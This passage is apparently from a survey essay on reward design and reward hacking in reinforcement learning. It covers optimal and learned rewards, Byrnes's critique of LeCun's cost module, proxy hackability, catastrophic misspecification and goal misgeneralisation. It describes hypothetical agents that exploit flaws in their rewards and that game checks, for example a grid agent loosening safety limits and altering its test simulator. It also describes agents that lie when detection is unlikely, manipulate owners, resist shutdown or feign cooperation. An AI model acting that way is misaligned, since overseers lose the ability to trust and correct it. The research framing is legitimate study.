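Curiosity bonuses usually depend on the agent's history, so the original theorem does not cover them. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends the theorem to potentials that depend on any variable, for tasks that end, and gives methods for converting an arbitrary bonus into a safe one. An agent that has reached an optimal policy cannot exploit the converted bonus, but an agent that is still learning might. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most successful robotics projects have used simpler bonuses without this guarantee.

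### When a harmless bonus is not enough

A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged can only help an agent reach that policy faster. Singh and colleagues cite a proof by Eric Wiewiora that adding such a bonus is equivalent to starting the agent with different value estimates, which learning gradually replaces. They argue that some agents need a more lasting change, and illustrate this with two experiments.

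In the first, food came in boxes. The agent had to open a box and eat at once, before the food escaped. In one version the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so no agent could gain fitness during that time. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. Agents with this reward learned to find and open boxes while they were empty and were ready to eat when the food appeared, whereas a temporary bonus might have worn off by then.

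In the second experiment, the agent had a limitation that more time could not overcome. A worm lay at the end of one of three short corridors. Whenever the agent ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two. The agent could see a worm only from the same square, and its world model did not account for where it had already looked. The model therefore predicted food in places where the agent had eaten before, and the agent often got stuck there.

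The reward was a weighted sum of two terms, one for eating and one for taking an action that the agent had not recently taken in the same place. Singh and colleagues measured the average number of worms eaten over 10,000 steps in 200 environments:

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's objective only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
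| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for what the designer wanted did worse than one given no reward. The best reward put most of its weight on novelty, which kept the agent searching all the corridors throughout its life. An agent that remembered where it had looked would need much less reward for novelty, so the best reward for one agent may be poor for another with the same task.

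These results show that, at least in small simulated worlds, the built-in signal should sometimes differ from the designer's goal. But the designer still has to measure that goal to compare candidate signals. Counting worms is easy, but a search for the household robot's best reward would require measuring its owners' contentment, which is harder.

### An inherited evaluation

Evolution selects through differences in survival and reproduction, without a designer to compare candidates. *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) simulated this process in a world of plants, carnivores, trees and walls. Each agent inherited the initial weights of two neural networks. The evaluation network rated the agent's present situation and stayed fixed for life. The action network chose what to do and changed through learning. Training made an action more likely if the evaluation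 rose after it and less likely if the evaluation fell.

Agents that ate enough and avoided being eaten could reproduce. Their offspring inherited the genes for both networks, with some variation, but not what the parents had learned. Populations that combined evolution with learning tended to survive longer than those with only one of the two.

In a long-lived population, the two networks' roles changed over the generations. At first, selection preserved genes that gave plants a high evaluation, and each agent used that evaluation to learn to approach them. Later agents inherited action networks that made them approach plants from birth. Selection then acted less strongly on the evaluation genes, which began to drift. Biologists call this replacement of learned behaviour by inherited behaviour the Baldwin effect. A population can therefore behave well although its built-in evaluation has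 deteriorated, and the deterioration might become apparent only when circumstances change and the agents have to learn again.

Singh and colleagues class the evaluation network as an evolved secondary reward, whereas agents in their own framework learn secondary rewards for themselves. More recent work still evolves agents' motives. The survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes robots whose evolved intrinsic reward controls how they explore, while hand-written rewards specify their tasks. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) goes further and tries to avoid any permanent objective set by the modeller.

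### Rewards learned by gradient or written by language models

Testing every candidate is slow because each test requires training an agent. Sorg, Singh and Lewis therefore proposed in 2010 that an agent could improve its reward function by gradient ascent while it was running. A later version for agents with neural network policies works roughly as follows:

1. The agent updates its policy parameters, θ, using an intrinsic reward with adjustable parameters η (eta).
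2. It measures how well the updated policy does on the designer's reward.
3. It calculates how a small change in η would have changed the policy update, and so the result in step 2.
4. It adjusts η in the direction that would have improved that result, and repeats the process.

In this arrangement the intrinsic reward changes as the agent learns, and the designer's reward is the fixed signal instead.

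In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), Zheng and colleagues instead trained the reward function over many lifetimes, each of which could include many attempts at a task. They judged each version by the designer's reward over a whole lifetime. The learned reward function could take the agent's entire history as input, so it could, for example, reward the agent for looking into a room only the first time.

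Metoyer's (2026) literature review, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, reports that these rewards also worked for other kinds of agent and when the environment's dynamics changed. It also describes two other approaches. Alet and colleagues searched for curiosity algorithms in the form of short programs, and found two that matched or outperformed published ones in very different domains. In *Eureka*, Ma and colleagues had a large language model write the reward function as code, then improved the code by evolutionary search. The resulting rewards outperformed those written by human experts on most of the tasks tested.

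Some of the researchers who learned rewards by gradient have since moved on to learning the whole update rule, which determines how an agent changes with experience. In 2025 Oh and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a rule discovered in this way surpassed existing rules on Atari games. It also beat several algorithms on benchmarks that were not used to discover it. A designer can read a reward written as code, but it is much harder to tell what a learned network or update rule encourages.

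### A search over four drives

Metoyer went back to a search space small enough to interpret. The agents moved around MiniGrid, a set of simple gridworlds with keys, doors and boxes. Each candidate reward had four drives, which responded to seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping one, and opening or closing something. The reward was the reduction in a weighted sum of squared needs, a version of the drive-reduction formula. Each drive had a weight, an amount by which one event relieved it, and a rate at which it built up again, so a candidate was a list of 12 numbers. The agent received this reward in addition to the reward for completing the task.

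The search used two training tasks, both of which required the agent to pick up a key and open a door. Metoyer scored each run by the area under its learning curve, which is the average success rate over training, so agents that learned earlier scored higher.

Two search methods, random sampling and CMA-ES, tested 120 candidates each. CMA-ES repeatedly shifted its sampling towards candidates that had scored well. Each candidate was used to train three agents on each task, for a total of 1,440 runs. Each method's top three candidates were then used to train ten new agents apiece on each task, bringing the total to 1,560. Metoyer published the protocol, including the later tests, before the search began, so the results could not influence the choice of tests.

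When Metoyer retested the finalists, all three from CMA-ES scored lower and all three from random search scored higher. The drop could be explained if the search had partly selected lucky runs, but luck alone does not explain the rise. The CMA-ES winner, called E, gave the following rewards at the start of an episode, each calculated by multiplying a weight by the square of the initial need, 0.5.

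| Event | Reward for the first occurrence | Does the need return? |
|---|---|---|
| New view | 0.14 | Yes, over about 258 steps |
| Pick up | 0.16 | No |
| Drop | 0.24 | No |
| Open or close | 0.10 | No |

E therefore encouraged the agent to do each type of thing once. Metoyer then trained 20 new agents with each of five rewards, on the two training tasks and on KeyCorridor, a task the search had never used. In KeyCorridor, the agent had to enter a side room to get the key and then unlock another door. Each entry gives the average learning-curve area, with the number of agents that solved the task in brackets.

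| Reward | DoorKey (training) | UnlockPickup (training) | KeyCorridor (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, from CMA-ES | 0.837 (20) | 0.349 (8) | 0.457 (4) |
| R, from random search | 0.867 (20) | 0.294 (3) | 0.298 (0) |
| Task reward only | 0.286 (8) | 0.003 (0) | 0.004 (0) |
| Task reward and novelty | 0.603 (17) | 0.006 (0) | 0.064 (0) |
| Hand-designed drives | 0.903 (20) | 0.073 (1) | 0.768 (20) |

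On the new task, E had a clearly larger area in all three of the published protocol's main comparisons: against R, the task reward alone, and the novelty bonus. The evidence that E helps agents solve the task completely is much weaker, since only 4 of 20 did so, and a difference between 4 and 0 could be due to chance (p = 0.053).

The hand-designed drives solved the new task in all 20 runs, but they had more information. They rewarded exploring, picking things up and opening doors, and on KeyCorridor the last two counted only the key and the locked door. On UnlockPickup, where any object or door counted, they did much worse than E. Metoyer suggests that E rewards opening the first door of any kind, so on KeyCorridor an agent may have already collected that reward before it reaches the locked door. The saved records do not include door openings, so he could not check this.

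E and R did not differ reliably on the training tasks, so the more sophisticated search had no clear advantage there. Metoyer tentatively suggests that only four yes-or-no features mattered much: positive weights on picking up and opening, and no return of either need. About 1 in 16 random candidates would have all four, which is 7 or 8 out of 120. Guessing might work much worse in a larger space of rewards.

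### The missing exploit

Metoyer also tested E with a reset action that had not existed during the search. The action carried no penalty and set all four needs to zero, so an agent that took it on the first step received the full 0.64 immediately. He trained 20 new agents on DoorKey with this action and 20 without it. With the action, the average area fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of agents that solved the task fell from 20 to 4. The agents with the action also did worse than those that had only the task reward, though that comparison used different random seeds.

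Near the end of training, the agents pressed the button on 7.9 per cent of steps, compared with 14.3 per cent for an agent choosing at random among its seven actions. Their behaviour was still much closer to random than that of agents without the button. A likely reason is that one press uses up the rewards for the key and the door, so E stops guiding the agent towards them. The agent would then have little more than the task reward, but that does not explain why it did even worse than agents that had only that reward from the start.

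The best policy under E still solves the task, because an agent can press the button once, collect 0.64 and then earn the task reward. So even when the best policy is the one the designer wants, the agent may not learn it. This limits the value of a guarantee like Ng and colleagues', which applies only to best policies. Metoyer found a similar collapse with a hand-designed reward in an earlier study.

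The search could not have penalised E for this weakness, because none of its environments had a reset action. The optimal-reward definition has the same limit, since it averages fitness only over the environments the designer includes. Metoyer recommends adding anticipated exploits and more varied tasks to the search. This might help with known shortcuts, but he did not test it, and it does not protect against shortcuts nobody has thought of.

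The study is a preprint by a single author, and all its tasks are small gridworlds. The evidence that E transfers comes from one new task. The reset test used one reward, one task and a button that carried no penalty for pressing it. A button that carried a penalty or was hard to find might do less damage.

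## Why is it hard to write a signal that asks for the right thing?

A program can easily count worms or check whether an agent has opened a door. Human joy and pain are much harder to measure, but LeCun wants built-in costs to depend on them. His 2022 paper presents its agent as controllable and steerable because the immutable cost module would make the agent find human joy pleasant and human pain unpleasant, and would penalize the use of dangerous tools. An agent that always acts to lower its cost would then treat people well and respect its guardrails, whatever else it learned.

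For this to work, someone has to write the cost terms for joy and pain, which the paper describes in only a few phrases. In 2023 Byrnes tried to work out what those terms would have to compute. His post, *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, concludes that nobody knows how to write a cost module that would give us strong reason to expect a highly capable agent to care about people or accept their control.

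### Drives that compete with kindness

Byrnes starts with the terms that are easy to write, such as a battery cost, which needs only a gauge. But if the household robot predicts that its owners might refuse to recharge it, it can lower its expected cost by sweet-talking them or by arranging to recharge without their permission. Pain and curiosity create similar incentives, since people can damage the robot or leave it with nothing new to explore. Researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence, because agents with very different goals have reason to seek some of the same means, such as resources and power, and to stop anyone from switching them off.

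Removing these drives would not solve the problem. The agent may need curiosity to learn, and a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell creates the same incentives. Treating the robot well might not help either. Byrnes points out that sociopaths also feel hunger and pain, and that they may return kindness only while it benefits them. The terms that reward kindness would therefore have to outweigh the others, and LeCun's weighted sum does not guarantee that they will.

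### A score for human welfare

Because LeCun does not say how to compute whether people are well, Byrnes supplies a procedure of his own, and accepts that LeCun may have had another in mind:

1. Record video from the robot's camera while it moves about at random.
2. Pay people to rate the frames from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether humans nearby are feeling joy, whether the robot is in human company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain.
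3. Combine the ratings in a weighted average, with a negative weight on pain.
4. Train a neural network to predict this average from any frame.
5. Freeze the network and put it in the cost module.

Byrnes calls the result the Prosociality Score Model. He imagines an agent that straps people into beds and gives them endless morphine and heroin, until they are delirious and thank it for keeping the drip running. These people are in the agent's company, joyful, grateful and free of pain, so the score could be close to perfect. Byrnes argues that the design gives no strong reason to expect the agent to avoid this outcome. He does not claim that the agent would necessarily want it, just as a person can know that heroin is pleasant without seeking it.

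In this example, the network may be working correctly. The problem is that the five questions don't ask whether people are free to leave, and adding that question would lower the score. Errors in the network itself are harder to correct. Byrnes imagines an agent that enjoys films of happy people because they trigger the score by mistake. It starts making its own films and discovers that certain odd textures raise the score far higher than anything in real life does.

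A more capable planner is more likely to find plans that score higher than they should. If one plan in a million receives a falsely excellent score, a robot that compares ten plans has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of encountering one. A robot that compares ten million will encounter about ten, and will choose one unless a genuinely good plan scores as well. The designer could penalise unfamiliar plans, but Byrnes expects the obvious versions of this penalty to stop the agent from learning new things or doing research. Even if the score were perfect, the critic could still predict it wrongly, which is a separate problem.

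### Reading joy from learned representations

One reader objected that LeCun's cost module would receive only the agent's learned description of the world, a long list of numbers, rather than video frames. This could help, because scenes with similar meanings might have similar descriptions even when they look different. But the numbers have no labels showing which of them, if any, represent something like joy.

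Byrnes replied that the labelling might become much harder, because the numbers may encode how the agent is thinking about a scene as well as what is in it. If one of the household robot's owners is physically comfortable but upset, Byrnes would want a low cost when the robot is considering the comfort and a high cost when it is considering the distress. A labeller watching the video cannot tell which the robot is considering, so they would first have to interpret the network.

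Retraining can also change what a fixed cost measures, as it could with the battery drive, and for human welfare it could reverse the cost's meaning. In a toy example, the first number in the description rises with human joy, the second rises with human pain, and the fixed cost is the second minus the first. If retraining swaps the two numbers and the rest of the world model adjusts to match, the model's predictions are just as good as before, but the unchanged cost function now makes the agent seek human pain and avoid human joy.

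Another reader suggested treating "immutable" as an extreme form of slow learning. If the most abstract parts of the world model also changed very slowly, perhaps hardly at all over five years, the cost function, the tools for interpreting the model and the people using them could keep up. But an agent that took years to learn a new abstract concept would be much less useful for research. The reader also proposed training separate networks to translate the descriptions into text, but did not know how to train them alongside the critic.

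Others in the discussion proposed starting with a network that had already learned from large amounts of video, then training a small classifier on examples of human feelings. Byrnes agreed that this was good practice and said he had assumed something like it. This approach should require fewer labels and make the classifier's scores more accurate in ordinary situations, but a planner could still search for situations where the classifier fails.

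### The Altruism Controller

The reader who proposed slow learning gave a fuller reply in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*. It adds a module called the Altruism Controller, which records how much the social and self-interested terms usually contribute to decisions at each level of planning. Saving energy might dominate when a robot decides how to move its arm, while people's happiness should dominate when it plans a day. If a plan for the day gave unusual weight to saving energy, or the situation were entirely new, the controller would make the agent reconsider at a higher level or adjust the module that proposes actions.

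This could catch a robot that neglects its owners to protect its battery. It would work less well against errors in the social terms themselves. The plan to drug the owners scores very well on those terms, so the controller would record it as unusually altruistic. The situation's novelty might still trigger a review, but the review would use the same faulty score.

The post acknowledges that the controller could fail or that the robot could tamper with it. It also suggests training parts of the critic to judge whether plans meet human standards in ethics, psychology, science and other disciplines, and perhaps giving the agent data from brain implants to help it detect unhappiness more directly. It concedes that people disagree about these disciplines and that giving an agent access to human thoughts might be dangerous. Byrnes replied that even if only one person's opinion mattered, he would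 not know what code to write. The proposal identifies useful things to monitor, but it still needs a correct measure of welfare.

### When can a proxy mislead?

If an exact measure is unavailable, a designer might settle for a simpler one that never points the wrong way. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, investigated whether such proxies exist. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, A and B, for which

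proxy(A) > proxy(B) but true(A) < true(B)

Here "proxy" and "true" are the expected total rewards under the two functions. In the example, a robot decides which of three rooms to clean, and each room has its own reward.

| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy reward | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together |
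| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone |

Small differences therefore decide whether a simplification is safe. The two safe cases also require that the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. In the first row's case, for example, a robot that always cleans only the attic has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. A robot that cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on nine days out of ten has a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9, so the worse robot gets the higher proxy reward.

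Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens generally. If an agent can choose from all policies, including random ones, the only unhackable proxies either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or rate all policies the same. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so for each reward function, one direction of change in those frequencies raises expected reward fastest. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward differ even slightly, some small change in behaviour raises the expected reward under one and lowers it under the other. The problem remains even if the agent can choose only from policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only from those nearly free of randomness.

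For a finite list of policies, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward almost always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition for this result, which is that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. It also proves a similar impossibility result for errors in world models, but finds no equivalent guarantee there for finite lists of policies. This matters for LeCun's planner, which could exploit errors in its world model as well as in its cost function.

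A hackable proxy need not lead to bad behaviour, which makes these results less alarming. The definition counts any pair of policies that the proxy ranks wrongly, including pairs the agent would never discover. Skalse and colleagues remark that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process, so it hardly matters if its proxy undervalues doing so. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, in which optimising a deliberately imperfect proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition, under which hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy produces less true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving.

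Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a safe setting, then checking the policy before release. This advice suits a system that stops using its reward after training, but LeCun's agent would keep minimising its cost in situations nobody had checked.

### What can a reward express?

Sometimes no reward function of the usual kind can describe the task. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied rewards that depend only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Such rewards cannot express the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid if the state contains only the agent's position. Moving north everywhere and moving east everywhere are both acceptable, but turning halfway is not, and the reward for each move cannot depend on earlier moves.

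The following problem has the same structure as another of their examples. The household robot passes two lamps every evening, and its owners want it to leave exactly one of them on. Let the rewards for leaving the hall lamp on or off be h₁ and h₀, and those for the landing lamp l₁ and l₀. The acceptable totals are h₁ + l₀ and h₀ + l₁, and the unacceptable ones are h₁ + l₁ and h₀ + l₀. The two acceptable totals add up to h₁ + h₀ + l₁ + l₀, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable totals cannot both be higher than both unacceptable ones.

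The designer can solve the lamp problem by adding the other lamp's position to the state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that Abel and colleagues later resolved one of their counterexamples by constructing richer states. A reward signal for human welfare may need a lot of such information. A patient who has asked for morphine and a captive who has not could look identical on camera, because the difference lies in what happened earlier. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines other difficult cases, including tasks with several objectives and tasks that require caution about risk.

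Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method for finding a reward. It calculates how often each state is visited by each acceptable policy and by the policies that differ from it by one action. It then solves linear inequalities to find a reward that makes the acceptable policies better. If no such reward exists, the method detects this. They tested it on random tasks in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward, and the proportion of such tasks grew as the acceptable policies became more varied.

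The method needs a complete description of the environment and a list of acceptable policies, and no designer could write either for a house full of people. A task may also have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. A fixed signal installed in every robot at the factory could therefore fail in some houses, even if a correct signal exists for each house.

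### Rewarding the means

Designers often reward something that usually leads to the goal, because it is easier to measure than the goal or because rewarding it speeds up learning. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a three-state model to show that this can produce very bad results.

The agent starts in a common state that pays 0. Each time it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability, ε. It then reaches an intermediate state that pays −1, where it can stay or move on. Moving on takes it to the goal, which pays a large reward, M, and sends it back to the common state. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on averages about 0.97 per step. An agent that stays in the intermediate state averages −1, the worst possible result.

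The intermediate state has a low reward but a high value, because the goal is one step away. Suppose the proxy mixes the two:

proxy = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

The number β (beta) measures how much the proxy rewards means as if they were ends. The table uses β = 0.05 and gives values and proxy rewards relative to the common state.

| State | True reward | Value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
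| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 97.1 | 3.9 |
| Goal | 100 | 99.0 | 99.95 |

Under the proxy, always moving on would earn about 1.0 per step on average, because the agent would spend nearly all its time trying to leave the common state. Staying in the intermediate state earns 3.9, so the agent stays there indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion, however small, produces this worst result if M is large enough and ε small enough. They expect similar trouble wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and the states leading to them are easy to occupy but unrewarding in themselves.

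A reward learned from human choices can unintentionally mix up what people want for its own sake with what they want for its consequences. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. Marklund and colleagues analyse a common learning method that assumes people compare only the rewards they can see. If people also consider what is likely to happen next, and the data compare single steps, the method learns the value function instead of the reward. They cite an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues that seems to show this effect. An agent playing Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder on the way to a key and never completed the level.

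A full battery is one such means. Suppose the designer gives the household robot a reward of 0.1 for every step on which its battery is full, and 5 for clearing the table, which requires spending 100 steps away from the dock. Staying at the dock for those 100 steps would give it 10, so the robot never clears the table. The original battery drive is safer because it only penalises a charge below 20 per cent, so a robot with enough charge gains nothing by waiting at the dock.

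Rewarding a means to a goal can help, as when Singh and colleagues' agents did better with a small penalty for thirst. Whether it helps depends on the size of the reward and on whether the agent can collect it repeatedly. A potential-based bonus, described in the previous section, avoids the problem of repeated collection by rewarding the agent for moving to a more valuable state instead of for staying there.

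### When would misspecification be catastrophic?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give conditions under which a capable agent with an imperfect reward does much worse than one that does nothing useful, such as a robot that sits harmlessly in its dock. The reward in their model depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about, and the designer fixes it before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns everything about that environment and chooses the policy that scores best on that reward.

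The paper compares this agent with two baselines. In the first, the agent acts without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes, so it is useless but safe, like a robot that falls over and lies still because its network is untrained. In the second, a highly capable agent maximises a reward unrelated to the designer's wishes, and could rearrange the world in ways that leave almost nothing people value. The paper calls performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between these two baselines.

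To stay above the threshold, v, the proxy must contain at least this much information about the true reward:

information ≥ D(v ‖ b) / p

Here b is the second baseline's average true reward plus half a standard deviation. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different two probabilities are and grows as b approaches 0. The probability p measures how reliably a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, averaged over possible environments, for whichever outcome is easiest to attain. The result assumes that each outcome's true reward is statistically independent of the other outcomes' true rewards and of which outcomes the environment allows.

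For example, if v is 0.5, b is 0.001 and p is one in a billion, then D is about 4 bits and the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or about half a gigabyte. A person choosing the better of two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so providing this much information would take at least 4 billion choices. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of such outcomes because the agent could not attain most of them.

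Their example of such a failure is an agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective systems shut equipment down, so the agent loosens the safety limits. It then alters the simulator so the code still passes. A less capable agent could not make either change without someone noticing or rejecting it.

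The theorem's main weakness is its assumption that rewards are independent. People who dislike one kitchen fire will dislike another, so real preferences generalise across many outcomes. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with identical rewards, and argue that the required information would still be enormous if similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. But the amount depends on how broad the groups are. If a designer could define even one very broad group that an agent can nearly always reach, such as "the house stays as it was", p would be close to 1 and the lower bound would be small.

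They also prove that limiting an agent's capability can make an imperfect reward useful. Under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information can improve on the safe baseline if the agent optimises it weakly enough. Developers already do something similar when they stop training early or keep a trained model close to an earlier version. The theorem shows that a suitable limit exists, but a designer would still have to find it.

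### Rewards that depend on thoughts

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025), Byrnes argues that designers consider too narrow a range of reward functions. He complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He illustrates the difficulty with a penalty for lying, which in practice is a penalty for getting caught, because the reward function responds only to detected lies.

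Suppose the household robot receives a reward of 1 for an undetected lie and −5 for a detected one. If its owners detect half its lies, its average reward for lying is −2. If they detect one in ten, the average is 0.4. The robot would therefore learn to lie when detection is unlikely.

In the companion post, *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world. He argues that such rewards will eventually produce agents that pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to do serious harm. A non-behaviorist reward also depends on what the agent is thinking. Curiosity rewards are a simple example, because they depend on the agent's predictions. Byrnes thinks human compassion also works this way, since a person can feel bad about harm that nobody will discover.

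An engineer might copy this by training a detector to recognise human distress in the robot's internal representations. The detector would learn only while a person was present and the robot could observe the distress directly. At other times, the robot would use the detector without updating it. If the robot then considered a plan that would secretly hurt someone, it would be penalised for the thought itself. Without the pause in learning, the detector might gradually learn to ignore the distress of people who are out of sight.

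Byrnes also wants agents to care about how they reach an outcome. He suggests scoring each plan partly on whether "the humans will remain in control". A reward for the final state alone would permit an agent to take control from people and return it later. His proposal does not meet the conditions of Marklund and colleagues' theorem, but someone would still have to write the test for human control.

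The proposals also have problems. A detector of distress in the robot's thoughts needs reliable labels for learned representations, which was also the difficulty with the welfare score. Training could also reward the robot for representing a harmful plan in a form the detector misses. Byrnes describes a dilemma about how long an agent's desires should keep adapting to its reward. If they adapt too much, the agent learns to exploit errors in the reward, but if they adapt too little, they depend on the order of its early experiences and the agent may extend them badly to new situations. He offers no general solution.

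One reader recommended mathematical methods for altering a reward so that an agent accepts shutdown or has no incentive to fool its monitors. These methods work only if the agent actually maximises its reward, so they conflict with Byrnes's idea of stopping the adaptation early. The same reader described the evidence for them as very weak because it comes from toy models. Another reader suggested that an agent should treat its reward as uncertain evidence of what is valuable, which would give it a reason to avoid irreversible actions. A third pointed out that developers of language models already use complex rewards, in which one model judges another's answers against written principles. Such rewards can express far more than a five-question score, but they are still behaviourist if the judging model sees only the answers.

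### Can ordinary engineering fix the objective?

LeCun's general answer to such worries is that engineers can refine objectives as they refine any other technology. They would build a limited system, observe its mistakes, correct the cost function and try again. On this view, if a system drugged humans, as in Byrnes's example, engineers would fix the fault in the next version, perhaps by adding a term for consent to the cost function.

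Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice, with some care. Marklund and colleagues accept in their 2026 paper that a designer can typically correct any particular failure after identifying it, but they object that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. In their earlier paper, they imagine a system that treats obsessive compulsive disorder and earns reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a short time. It therefore keeps setting short exercises and never cures anyone. The provider would fix this once it noticed, but the system might then settle on another intermediate step.

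Correcting a fault also requires access to the cost function. LeCun says the function must be closed to outside modification, so engineers might be able to correct it only in the next version, while agents already in use kept the old function. Marklund and colleagues suggest letting an agent keep learning what people want as it works, which would reduce the need to get everything right at the start, but the reward would then no longer be fixed.

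The disagreement depends largely on whether people could notice and survive serious faults when they first appear. Byrnes doubts that trial and error is enough. He compares LeCun's plan to engineering a new intelligent species without first working out how to make it care about humans, and argues that all other work on such a project should stop until someone solves that problem. Otherwise, researchers might publish a method for building capable agents before anyone knew how to make them kind.

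## Will the agent's learned goals match the signal?

Even if a designer solves these problems and gives the household robot exactly the right signal, the robot acts on a critic and policy that it learned from limited experience. If something other than the intended goal predicted the signal equally well in that experience, the robot may have learned to pursue that instead.

Imagine that every dock in the factory had a green light. The critic has an input for the dock's shape, which equals 1 when a dock is in view, and an input for green light, which equals 2 because the light is bright. Reaching a dock is worth 10, and the critic predicts

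V = w₁ × shape + w₂ × light

In the factory, the two inputs always occur together, so any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 10 predict perfectly. Weights of 10 and 0 would give all the value to the dock, and weights of 0 and 5 would give it all to the green light. More data from the same factory would fit all of these weights equally well.

The learning rule determines which weights the critic learns. If both weights start at 0 and each update changes a weight in proportion to its input, the green light's weight grows twice as fast because its input is twice as large. Training ends with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 4, so the light accounts for 8 of the 10. In a house where the dock has a white light and the internet router has a green one, the critic assigns 2 to the dock and 8 to the router. The robot crosses the house without bumping into anything and parks beside the router. If the factory had also used docks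 without a green light, only w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0 would have fitted the training data.

Researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation when an agent competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal that matched the signal only in training. A robot that got stuck behind the sofa would instead have a failure of capability. If the robot keeps learning in the house, the value it assigns to the router falls because visiting it brings no charge. Nothing corrects the mistake if the robot stopped learning at the factory.

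### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) deliberately produced such failures in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used Procgen, a set of arcade-like games with levels generated by a program, and changed one feature between training and testing.

| Game | Rewarded in training | Change in the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reaching a coin, always at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Ran to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin |
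| Maze | Reaching cheese, always in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with a line | Reaching a yellow diagonal line | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 cases |
| Keys and Chests | Opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

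The rewards were correct in all four games. Keys and Chests differs from the others because collecting keys never matched the reward perfectly. The agent needed keys to earn the reward, and it came across them more often than it opened chests, which probably made keys easier to learn from. In the test, it sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already owned, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

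In CoinRun, the agent went for the coin much more often when 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. The maze agent needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

They also examined the critic and the policy separately. Across 950 images from CoinRun, the critic gave high values to the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so a policy that followed it would have stopped there. Instead, the agent passed through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to value the wall and the policy had learned to move right, but neither had learned to seek the coin. A designer who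 trained a perfect critic could therefore still get a policy that pursues something else.

An agent can score badly by behaving aimlessly, so saying that it has learned the wrong goal needs some justification. In a small gridworld, Langosco and colleagues compared how likely a path would be if the agent were heading for some square with how likely it would be under an arbitrary policy with no goal. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a goal-directed agent had produced a path that led competently to the wrong square, and 0.0674 for a path on which the agent got stuck. The method becomes intractable in large environments, so for the games they relied on the agents' visible behaviour.

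### When competence makes things worse

The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also requires that the agent be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new setting. The paper's main example is an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. In training, it learned to follow an expert bot that visited them in the correct order. When the researchers substituted a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that bot too and was penalised repeatedly, although it could observe its past rewards. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

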